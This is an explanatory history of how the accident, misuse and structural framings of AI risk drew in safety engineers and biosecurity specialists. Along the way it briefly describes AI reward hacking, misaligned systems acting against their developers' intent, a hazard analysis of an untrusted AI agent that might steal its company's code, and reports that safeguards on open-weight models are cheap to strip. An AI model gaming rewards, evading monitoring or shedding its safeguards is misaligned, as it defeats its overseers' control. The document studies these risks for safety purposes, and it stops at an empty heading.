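# Accident, misuse and structural framings of AI risk and the experts each brought in

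## Accident, misuse and structural risk: what the terms mean

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by how the harm comes about. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its developers or users did not intend, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone. Misuse risk is harm from people deliberately using an AI system for harmful ends, such as a fraudster cloning a relative's voice to ask for money over the phone. Structural risk is harm from how AI changes incentives and competition, or from how these shape AI, even if nobody errs or intends harm. For example, if AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable to sell, a shop that doesn't collect and sell its customers' data is at a disadvantage against shops that do. Customers then lose privacy even though every shop obeys the law and every system works as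 its developers intended.

The labels also suggest different kinds of experts. An engineer who builds vision systems could help with the car crash, a fraud investigator with the cloned voice, and an economist with the shops. Researchers gave the labels roughly their current form between 2016 and 2019, and since around then biologists, security researchers, historians, game theorists and economists have taken up work on AI risk. The labels may have brought in some of these professions but not others, and it takes some care to say what would count as evidence either way.

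### What a framing is

A framing is a way of describing a problem that makes some causes, remedies and experts look relevant and others irrelevant. Much of the theory comes from research on news and persuasion. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable in a text, to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters treated foreign civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression and praised American support for the other side.

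Entman's list does not include experts, but the cause and the remedy affect which experts people consult, because whoever understands the cause or can carry out the remedy looks like the person to ask. Suppose a self-driving car runs over a pedestrian. If the description of the crash starts with the vision system, the people to call are machine-learning engineers. If it starts with a stranger who stuck tape on a stop sign to fool the car, the people to call are security specialists. If it starts with a rival firm whose launch date made managers cut the testing short, an economist or a political scientist has more to say than an engineer.

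Entman's main evidence that wording alone can change people's choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked subjects to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One version described the outcomes as lives saved. Programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72 percent chose A. The other version described the same outcomes as deaths, so programme A meant that 400 people would certainly die, and only 22 percent chose it.

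Entman also points out that a frame works as much by what it omits as by what it includes. In the history of AI risk, a profession can therefore be overlooked without anyone arguing against it. He adds that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, who bring their own ideas to what they read. That caution applies more strongly to careers than to questionnaires, because changing one's field of research can take years, while ticking programme A takes no effort.

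### How the three labels came together

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the definition of an AI accident that later writers cite: "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system badly and put it to practical use. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, were machine-learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They explicitly framed accidents as practical problems with current machine-learning techniques, which they thought more productive than the focus in public discussion on superintelligent machines with badly specified goals. They said they supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left these topics outside the paper's scope.

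A year later, *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017) urged people working on AI safety to talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents", because the choice of words could shape AI policy and AI research communities. So at least one person proposed the accident framing as a way to win over researchers, though the proposal doesn't show whether it worked.

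*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is a long report on misuse. It contrasts its subject, intentional harm, with the unintended harms that AI safety researchers study. It leaves out mass unemployment and races in which competing developers skimp on safety, though it describes such threats as real and urgent.

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) labelled the omitted risks as structural in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay on the law and national security website Lawfare. They called the division into misuse and accident "a prevailing approach in the field" and argued that it missed harms with structural causes. Dafoe had also helped write the 2018 report, which drew that division.

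The three terms came into common use fairly quickly. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal analysis of the European Union's draft AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks as if readers knew the terms, and its footnotes point to the works of 2016, 2018 and 2019. The three-part division is now one of many frameworks for AI risk. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74.

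### Which experts each framing consults

Zwetsloot and Dafoe linked each framing of AI risk to different kinds of experts, a claim examined in the rest of this history. People concerned with misuse, they observed, stress the need to learn from experts in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, where the technology can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. People concerned with accidents look to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Many initiatives also include ethicists, because decisions about and by AI systems often raise ethical questions. A structural perspective, they argued, calls for social scientists and historians too, many of whom spend their careers studying how climate change, segregation or war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it.

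The framings call for different experts because each implies that something different would have had to change to prevent the harm.

| Framing | What would have to change | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The motives, incentives or access of a malicious person | Specialists in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology |
| Accident | The patience, competence or caution of an engineer | Machine-learning scientists and engineers |
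| Structural | The situation that pushes many people towards the same risky choice | Social scientists and historians |

Their account of misuse and accidents describes the field in 2019 from the view of two people who worked in it, and gives no counts. In writing about structure, they were appealing for more social scientists to work on AI. They said fairly plainly that demand for social scientists would need a matching supply, and that social scientists had been slow to pay attention to AI. Both came from the study of international politics, so from the start the structural framing had advocates in one of the professions it favoured, though this does not make them wrong about the need for social science.

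They also noted that economists were an exception, because they had already been paying attention to AI. If economists were working on AI before anyone had published the structural label, the label cannot be what first drew them to it.

### Where the borders are unclear

The three categories overlap, and people disagree about what the terms imply, including "structural". *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, distinguishes two uses of the term. It can refer to a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, by asking which incentives made it more likely. It can also refer to a category of risks that arise mostly from incentives. Asking what share of AI risk is structural makes sense only in the second use, since every risk has some structural causes. Answering that question requires specifying how large a part incentives must play for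 a risk to belong in the category.

If structural risk is a separate category, social scientists study that part of the field and accidents are left to the engineers. If it is instead a perspective on risk in general, social scientists have something to contribute on every accident, and engineers and biologists have a reason to care about incentives.

Sources differ on whether misalignment, an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, counts as an accident. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, reported a common scheme that sorts disasters by who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved (misuse), the AI (misalignment), or nobody with power over events (accident). She doubted that the scheme helped much with specific scenarios. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also separates misalignment from accidents, on the grounds that a misaligned system knowingly acts against its developers'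 intent. The broader definition of accident risk given above includes misalignment, because the developers did not intend the behaviour, whatever the system "wanted". Amodei and colleagues seem to agree, since their leading source of accidents is a badly specified objective.

"Accident" is the most disputed of the terms. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that the word makes a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable and so excuses the people who took it. ("X-risk" is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) He classed the large majority of AI x-risk as structural and compared it to climate change.

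Several researchers who replied to Krueger understood "accident" differently. One said that in engineering and industry an accident is typically a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated. Another noted that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point but still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution.

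This dispute is partly about connotations, which differ by profession and so affect who feels addressed. Policy scholars have their own usage. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorts causal stories about public problems into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent, and *Developing Causal Stories* explains her accidental causes as fate or luck, such as hurricanes, for which no one is at fault. An AI accident, as Amodei and colleagues use the term, involves a designer's mistake. A reader trained on Stone's categories could easily take "AI accident" to mean something nobody could have prevented, while someone trained in plant safety would take it as the start of an inquiry.

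### How to tell whether a framing recruited anyone

The evidence on which experts each framing brought in is historical, because nobody assigned some professions to hear about misuse and others to hear about accidents. Kahneman and Tversky, by contrast, could give different wordings to different groups and compare the answers. Four questions help to interpret the historical evidence.

Whether a text invited the profession is the easiest question to answer, but the answer proves the least. Amodei and colleagues offered machine-learning researchers problems that were ready for experiment. Brundage and colleagues recommended bringing more domain experts into the discussion, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe named the disciplines they wanted. But an invitation in print may not match who counts as a colleague. A field could welcome historians on paper while its hiring committees and reviewers pass them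 over. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes the concept that members of a community believe they are applying (the manifest concept) from the one that governs how they apply the word in practice (the operative concept), and argues that the two differ among AI safety researchers.

A text cannot have brought in experts who were already involved before it was published. The report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, a full year before publication, and experts on cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism attended. The report cannot have brought those experts in, but the misuse framing might have, if the organisers used it when deciding whom to invite. A framing is in use before the text containing it is published, so a gap of a year or so between publication and the experts' arrival, in either direction, shouldn't carry much weight.

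If a framing drew experts into AI risk, there should be some visible link between the two, such as a job advertised in the framing's terms, a grant whose stated purpose repeats them, or a technique that moved from the experts' old field to the new one. Brundage and colleagues proposed borrowing practices from computer security, including red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points. If security researchers later did this work on AI systems, and their employers gave misuse as the reason, that would be fairly good evidence that the framing drew them in. Without such a link, it may be a coincidence that experts arrived after being invited.

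Three rival explanations come up repeatedly and might fit better. A new AI model may have given a profession something to study, in which case its members should arrive soon after the model's release, whatever framing was current. A funder may have paid for the work, in which case arrivals should follow the grants and thin out when the grants stop. Or the experts may already have been interested, as Dafoe was. In 2017, two years before the Lawfare essay, he spoke at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and called for urgent research on the international dynamics likely to arise from AI.

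These rival explanations do not rule out the framing's influence. A funder may choose historians over engineers because it has come to think of AI risk as structural, in which case the framing affects who gets funded. Grant documents can sometimes settle whether this happened. If they give the framing as the reason for backing one profession over another, it had some influence. If the funder had already been backing the same people for years under a different description, the framing probably had very little.

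### Kinds of evidence, and the terms that go with them

Sorting the evidence by framing would place each profession under the framing that supposedly attracted it, which assumes a link that the evidence should test. For example, cybersecurity specialists may test whether an AI system can break into a network. The result is relevant to misuse if a criminal gives the order, and to accidents if the system does it unasked. Sorting by kind of evidence avoids assuming that link and groups together studies with similar limitations. A controlled trial can measure how much an AI system helped its participants without showing whether anyone would attempt an attack. A historical comparison may suggest a mechanism, but usually from a handful of cases.

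Safety engineers brought hazard analysis, a systematic search for system states that could lead to harm, done before harm occurs. One version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, including the people in it. Biosecurity specialists brought controlled trials of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Cybersecurity specialists brought capability tests, which measure what an AI system can do, such as completing a simulated network attack.

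International relations scholars contributed historical comparisons and the idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind. Game theorists built formal models of races between developers. Economists brought employment data and growth models, some of them about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

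This report uses three more terms to discuss evidence about the researchers themselves. AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI systems. Catastrophic-risk research deals with ways AI could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm. Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. In a network of co-authors, high homophily means that people mostly write papers with others in their own group.

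## Accident reports and hazard analysis from safety engineers

When Amodei and colleagues defined an AI accident in 2016, they were writing for other machine-learning researchers. In a fuller version of the definition, Amodei and colleagues listed the mistakes they had in mind: specifying the wrong objective function (the formula that scores how well a system is doing), carelessness about the learning process, and other machine-learning errors. A tired operator or a manager who cancels inspections doesn't appear on the list. Their five research problems follow the same pattern:

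- **Side effects.** A system does damage that its objective never mentions, such as a robot that breaks whatever stands in its way.
- **Reward hacking.** A system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as when a game-playing program collects points and never finishes the race.
- **Scalable oversight.** Checking the true objective costs too much to do often, so designers rely on a cheaper substitute.
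- **Safe exploration.** A system that learns by trial and error can do harm during the trials.
- **Distributional shift.** A system meets inputs that differ from its training data and handles them badly.

In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) likewise wanted to ground safety concerns in "real machine learning research". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) noted that some of the problems were already in OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing learning algorithms on simulated tasks. A researcher with a simulator could start studying reward hacking without access to a car or a hospital. This approach suited machine-learning researchers very well but offered rather little work for safety engineers.

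### "AI accidents" for policymakers

The 2017 proposal to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk" was aimed at a wider audience, including policymakers and sceptical researchers. The reasoning was that "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction and dismiss the whole subject. "AI accidents" implies that nobody meant any harm, and it covers a continuous scale from a self-driving car crash to a "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical superintelligent system that destroys the world while making paperclips. People who disagreed about the most extreme scenarios could still agree to support research on less severe accidents.

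Some readers thought this agreement would be partly an illusion. One replied that AI researchers already care about accidents in the narrow sense, so they might endorse preventing "AI accidents" while thinking only of car crashes. Another said that an accident sounds like a one-off departure from normal behaviour, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that a system does harm by following its specification exactly. The proposer granted that people might confuse the two concerns but thought the risk low enough to accept. The objection seems right at least about surveys and funding, where people need to know which problem is meant. It also complicates any history of recruitment, because an engineer who works on AI accidents to prevent car crashes isn't necessarily working on the problem of superintelligence.

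The phrase did reach policymakers in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief written for them at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The brief describes three kinds of failure. In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control it. In one invented example of a specification failure, a power company's software runs turbines past their physical limits during a heat wave because its algorithm ignores wear and tear. The brief credits the categories to the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so even a brief for policymakers sorted accidents the way machine-learning researchers did.

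Their list of risk factors would look more familiar to a safety engineer. It includes competitive pressure, complex systems, systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene, distracted users, and many copies of one flawed model. Their example of competitive pressure was the 737 MAX, which contains no machine learning but which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus.

Complexity and speed resemble the two conditions in the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal-accident theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody can foresee, and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. He thought such systems would occasionally have serious accidents however careful their staff were. If he is right, more careful engineering can't fully compensate for too much complexity and speed.

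Arnold and Toner recommended sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding safety research, developing standards and tests, and cooperating across borders. One of their models for sharing information was the federal database of aviation incidents, an idea borrowed from safety engineering. Their four recommendations do not include having developers do a hazard analysis before they put a system into use.

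### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Engineers have used Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s to look for trouble before it happens. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps. Engineers list everything a component or process has to do, and then the ways in which each function could fail. They give every failure three scores from 1 to 10, for the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting it. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and the engineers deal with the highest numbers first. (Rismani and colleagues' summary runs the detection scale the other way, from least to most likely to be detected. The multiplication only makes sense if a high score means a failure is hard to notice.)

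Suppose a company tests a self-driving car with two employees on board. The software might misclassify a pedestrian as an unknown object. That could kill someone, so engineers rate its severity 10. It happens now and then, so they rate its likelihood 4. With two people watching, somebody will probably notice in time, so they rate detection 3. The priority number is 10 × 4 × 3 = 120. A frozen display might get 3 × 6 × 1 = 18, so the engineers address the pedestrian failure first.

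If the company then takes one employee out of the car, the detection score might rise to 7 and the priority number to 280. FMEA can therefore show the danger in a staffing decision if someone repeats the scoring. One weakness is that very different failures can get the same priority number. A fatal failure that rarely happens (10 × 2 × 3) and a trivial one that happens constantly (2 × 10 × 3) both get 60.

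### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

STPA starts from a different idea of what causes accidents, which Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, proposed in the early 2000s. On her account an accident can happen even though every part does what its designers specified, if the people, machines and organisations involved fail to constrain one another properly. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas later turned this idea into a method, which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, summarise in four steps:

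1. Identify the losses, meaning anything a stakeholder values and could lose, such as a life. Then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. The analysts also draw a boundary around the parts over which designers or operators have some control.
2. Draw the control structure. This diagram shows which controllers give commands, what they control, and what feedback they get. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, and it acts on its own model of the situation.
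3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts ask whether a hazard could arise because the command is missing, wrong, mistimed, or lasts too long or too short a time.
4. Work out loss scenarios, the circumstances that could produce each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a mistaken model of the situation. These become safety requirements.

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how each part might fail and how urgent each failure is. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) assigns no probabilities, and it can identify a dangerous command even when the part that issued it is working perfectly.

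### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The facts in the report fit the steps of STPA, though the investigators organised them differently.

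The loss was the death of a road user. The hazard was a car on course to hit someone when neither the software nor the operator in the driver's seat was about to prevent the collision. The control structure runs from the state of Arizona, which allowed the tests, through Uber's managers and the operator, down to the driving software and the brakes.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. After each change it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it treated her either as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. It did not predict that she would be squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer steer around her.

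Two separate decisions by Uber then kept the car from braking hard. The first concerned Uber's own software. To avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car didn't alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in that case, rather than brake as hard as it could to make the crash less severe.

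The second decision was to switch off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that its braking system was not compatible with Uber's at the time.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

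| Controller | Control action | How it was unsafe | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake hard | Missing | The one-second delay, then the rule against hard braking only to soften a crash |
| Volvo's own system | Brake hard | Missing | Uber had switched it off |
| Operator | Take over | Too late, 0.02 seconds before impact | She was watching her phone, and the car gave no alert until the last 0.2 seconds |
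| Uber's managers | Supervise operators | Rarely done | They could review operators' behaviour afterwards but seldom did |
| State of Arizona | Vet the tests | Missing | It had no safety-focused approval process |

A component-by-component review of the crash finds two faults, software that didn't recognise a pedestrian and an operator who wasn't watching the road. Both matter, and the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. But inspectors found no defect in the brakes, the car recorded no sensor failure, and the one-second delay worked as Uber had designed it. A search for broken parts would miss the danger in how the arrangements combined, because Uber relied on the operator in the very emergencies where the software held back and didn't alert her when it was doing so.

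A good FMEA team might still have caught some of this, for instance by listing "car does not brake" as a failure. But a team working from the design documents could easily have listed the delay as a function, since Uber had added it on purpose.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan and that, less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture.

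Such a table is easy to fill in after an investigation. Nobody knows whether an STPA done in 2017 would have persuaded Uber to keep the second operator, and a company without a safety plan may not act on a hazard analysis. Still, the remedies were fairly ordinary. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and let Volvo's safety systems run alongside its own. Fortune reported that Uber also told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Known precautions would probably have prevented the crash, so it is a poor example of a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

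### Trials of hazard analysis on AI systems

Some safety engineers were studying machine learning before the 2016 paper called for work on AI accidents. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learning components, the earliest from 2015 and ten from 2021 alone. Self-driving road vehicles are the most common subject, and most of the others are ships, drones and robots. None of the papers analyses a large language model. The safety engineers seem to have taken up machine learning more because it entered products their profession already looked after than because of the accident framing. The survey only covers papers that mention STPA or its parent theory in the title or abstract, so other safety engineers may have come by other routes.

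In the same survey, only two of the 31 papers used the method to model how developers built the system as well as how it operated. This is a gap because training data can make a learning system go wrong, and engineers may not discover the problem by watching the system in use.

Companies that build general AI products had much less contact with hazard analysis. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods, FMEA and STPA, before discussing it. Participants strongly agreed that both would bring useful structure to an often improvised process, but found it harder to imagine their employers using them. One product manager said that "you would need to hire an entirely new type of person into these companies".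 Research teams earned credit for publications and product teams for launches, and a review could delay both.

That remark is direct evidence about recruitment, though it comes from one person. Six years after Amodei and colleagues defined AI accidents, a manager responsible for risk at a technology company thought of safety engineers as people the industry had yet to hire. The study is limited as a test of the methods themselves because none of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, most worked for large multinational companies, and they gave first impressions after a few minutes' explanation.

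In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues went further and applied STPA to a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The team found that STPA's steps carried over to all three but needed adapting, because AI systems differ in how opaque they are and how much they do on their own. They wrote up the changes as a guideline called PHASE. The study is decent evidence that trained analysts can apply STPA to such systems if developers cooperate, but weaker evidence that the results make anyone safer, since it rests largely on the analysts' own experience of using the method.

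Cost is another obstacle to hazard analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to reduce it by having a language model do much of the listing while people made the judgements. Their test case was a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 and designed safeguards for three. Listing the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Some were worth identifying, such as the chance that the chatbot would send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. But such a long list for a trail recommender suggests that the scarce resource is judgement about which hazards matter, which an experienced safety engineer would contribute.

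Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to the most advanced AI. In his hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent that it doesn't fully trust do research on the company's own systems, and wants to prevent the theft of its code. Mylius mapped who could monitor or stop the agent and asked how each of their actions might go wrong, for instance if the team in charge shut the agent down too late. He concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, though one hypothetical case can't show how often it would.

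He also cites a pilot study at Google, which was about the reliability of a service, not AI. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That number was estimated in hindsight for one company's systems, but the study suggests that an STPA need not be prohibitively expensive.

### The complaint that AI safety took the words without the methods

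Several researchers have complained that AI safety adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. Rismani and colleagues put it mildly in *From Silos to Systems*, writing that the AI community has been slow to embrace established safety practice. Mylius found in 2025 that leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. He also quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who proposed in 2023 using STPA to study the behaviour that emerges when parts of an AI system interact.

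Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested the 2016 vocabulary by comparing three of its five research problems with real cases. Safe exploration seems to fit the Uber crash, since the car was on a public road to gather data for a system that was still learning. A machine-learning researcher might then study how a system should behave when its supervisor is absent. But Raji and Dobbe's main observation is that Uber already had a way of checking on its operators, which its managers rarely used, and a better learning algorithm would not solve that problem. This observation holds even though they overstate slightly when they call the company's safety culture the official cause, since the NTSB listed it as a contributing factor.

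Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser that IBM built with a Texas hospital, which cost the hospital $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the system from learning from patient records, so it relied on published guidelines and studies. The hospital's doctors never had enough confidence in the system to use it on patients, and the hospital closed the project. For side effects, they discuss a lawsuit over Netflix's release of customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. They argue that in such cases a company may know that it is benefiting at someone else's expense. The word "accident" then fits badly, because it implies that the designers meant well and were surprised.

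Raji and Dobbe picked only a handful of cases to fit three problems, so their cases can't show how often the 2016 vocabulary misleads people. Amodei and colleagues also never offered their list as a guide to accident investigation. But the cases show that a researcher could solve the technical problem and leave the main causes of a death like Herzberg's in place.

Defenders of AI safety have a reasonable reply, much of which comes from people who favour hazard analysis. STPA was developed for technologies where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, whereas people disagree about which effects of a chatbot count as harm. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that guesses people's gender. A hazard analysis might make it marginally safer, but it can't settle whether anyone should automate that judgement.

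Hazard analysis also needs the system to have a defined use. Someone analysing a braking system knows roughly where the car will go and who will be near it. A language model may help one person with homework and another with a medical question, and its developer can't list every situation in advance. Several of those interviewed in 2022 raised this problem, and the researchers agreed that general-purpose systems needed further study.

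The reply is stronger against analysing a general-purpose model on its own than against analysing a particular deployment. Mylius could draw a control structure because he specified what the agent was for, who supervised it and what the company stood to lose. A hospital adopting a chatbot could do the same, as could an AI company using agents in its own research. The developer of a general model would still have many analyses to do or delegate, with no guarantee that they cover the use that goes wrong. But this difficulty does not explain why a company would skip the analysis for deployments it runs itself.

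### What accident evidence leaves out

Accident investigators study accidents that have already happened, and they work best from detailed records. The NTSB had video from inside the Uber car and a log that timed its software's decisions to a fraction of a second. For harms that have never happened, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, analysts can only imagine the loss and work backwards, as Mylius did. Their conclusions depend heavily on whether the imagined scenario is realistic.

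Pressure from outside the organisation is harder to capture. STPA can include regulators, and the NTSB made recommendations to Arizona and the federal road safety agency, but a rival company gives Uber no commands and Uber's engineers can't control it. An analyst can write "management cut the second operator" into a loss scenario without asking whether competitors made the cut attractive. Fortune noted that General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two people per car, so competition evidently didn't force every firm to make the same choice. An investigation of one crash isn't designed to collect the evidence needed to compare firms in this way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash in 2019 to argue for a structural view.

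Deliberate attackers pose a different difficulty, because engineers using FMEA score how often a failure is likely to occur, while an attacker looks for a rare failure and causes it on purpose, as often as it is useful. Engineers have adapted STPA into a version that covers attacks, called STPA-sec, and five of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed dealt with security as well as safety. Arnold and Toner's brief on accidents includes a scenario in which insurgents paint patterns on school buses so that an air force's targeting software identifies the buses as enemy vehicles. In these cases the attacker is trying to make the AI system fail. Hazard analysis has less to offer when the system works properly and helps someone do harm, because analysts would need to know how much difference its help makes, and accident reports don't measure that.

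## Controlled trials from biosecurity specialists

To find out how much an AI system helps someone who means harm, researchers have to know how well that person would do without it. Biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease, approached this with controlled trials, a method familiar from medicine. Researchers give one group a treatment and a similar group an alternative, then compare the results. In these trials, the treatment is a chatbot and the alternative is usually the internet. The first sizeable public trials came out in January 2024, almost two years after the first prominent warning.

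### The warnings of 2022 and 2023

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small American drug company explored the misuse of its own software. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the company to speak at a conference about how people might misuse its technology. The software proposes new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For the talk, the company's scientists made it favour toxicity, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The scientists made none of them, so nobody knows how many would work. They admitted they had been naive about misuse in their decades of designing drugs by computer. Weapons specialists had raised the question with AI developers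 before ChatGPT existed.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave biosecurity specialists a system that anybody could use. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) that within an hour the chatbots had suggested candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the advice would work.

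In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who had led the 2016 paper on AI accidents and now ran the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with biosecurity experts. He said chatbots could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk, based on a straightforward extrapolation, that they would supply all the missing steps within two or three years.

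President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and its definition of dual-use models included those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire biological weapons. The reporting rule covered general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order also required officials to draw up a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and suppliers to federally funded researchers would have to follow it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

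Tom Inglesby, a doctor who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to another Senate subcommittee in November 2023. He warned that AI could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens and asked for stronger safeguards, including on synthetic DNA. His centre dates from 1998, so his interest in biological weapons predates his concern about AI.

### Why the misuse framing suited biosecurity

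People like Inglesby already had the concepts that the misuse framing required. Biologists had argued for years about dual-use research. In 2004 the US National Research Council listed kinds of experiment that deserved extra review. In 2012 the government adopted a policy on risky pathogen research, after two teams made a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets. US law also restricts who may work with the most dangerous pathogens and requires background checks. Since 2010 the government has advised companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen both the sequence and the customer.

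These practices carry over to AI fairly directly. Testing a model before release resembles reviewing a risky experiment, and filtering a chatbot's answers resembles screening DNA orders. A developer can also reserve a model's biological abilities for vetted scientists, much as a laboratory restricts access to its freezers.

The resemblance doesn't hold for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can't take back a model once people have copies, whereas a DNA supplier can refuse to ship an order. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the policy research institute, describes her team's tests of several open-weight models. The team found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap.

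The misuse framing may also have been easier for AI companies to accept than hazard analysis, because the wrongdoer is someone outside the company. A developer can consult biosecurity specialists without admitting that its own engineering is careless. This is a guess about motives, but it would help explain why Anthropic was working with biosecurity experts in 2023, when AI companies still had little contact with safety engineers.

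### From alarming answers to uplift

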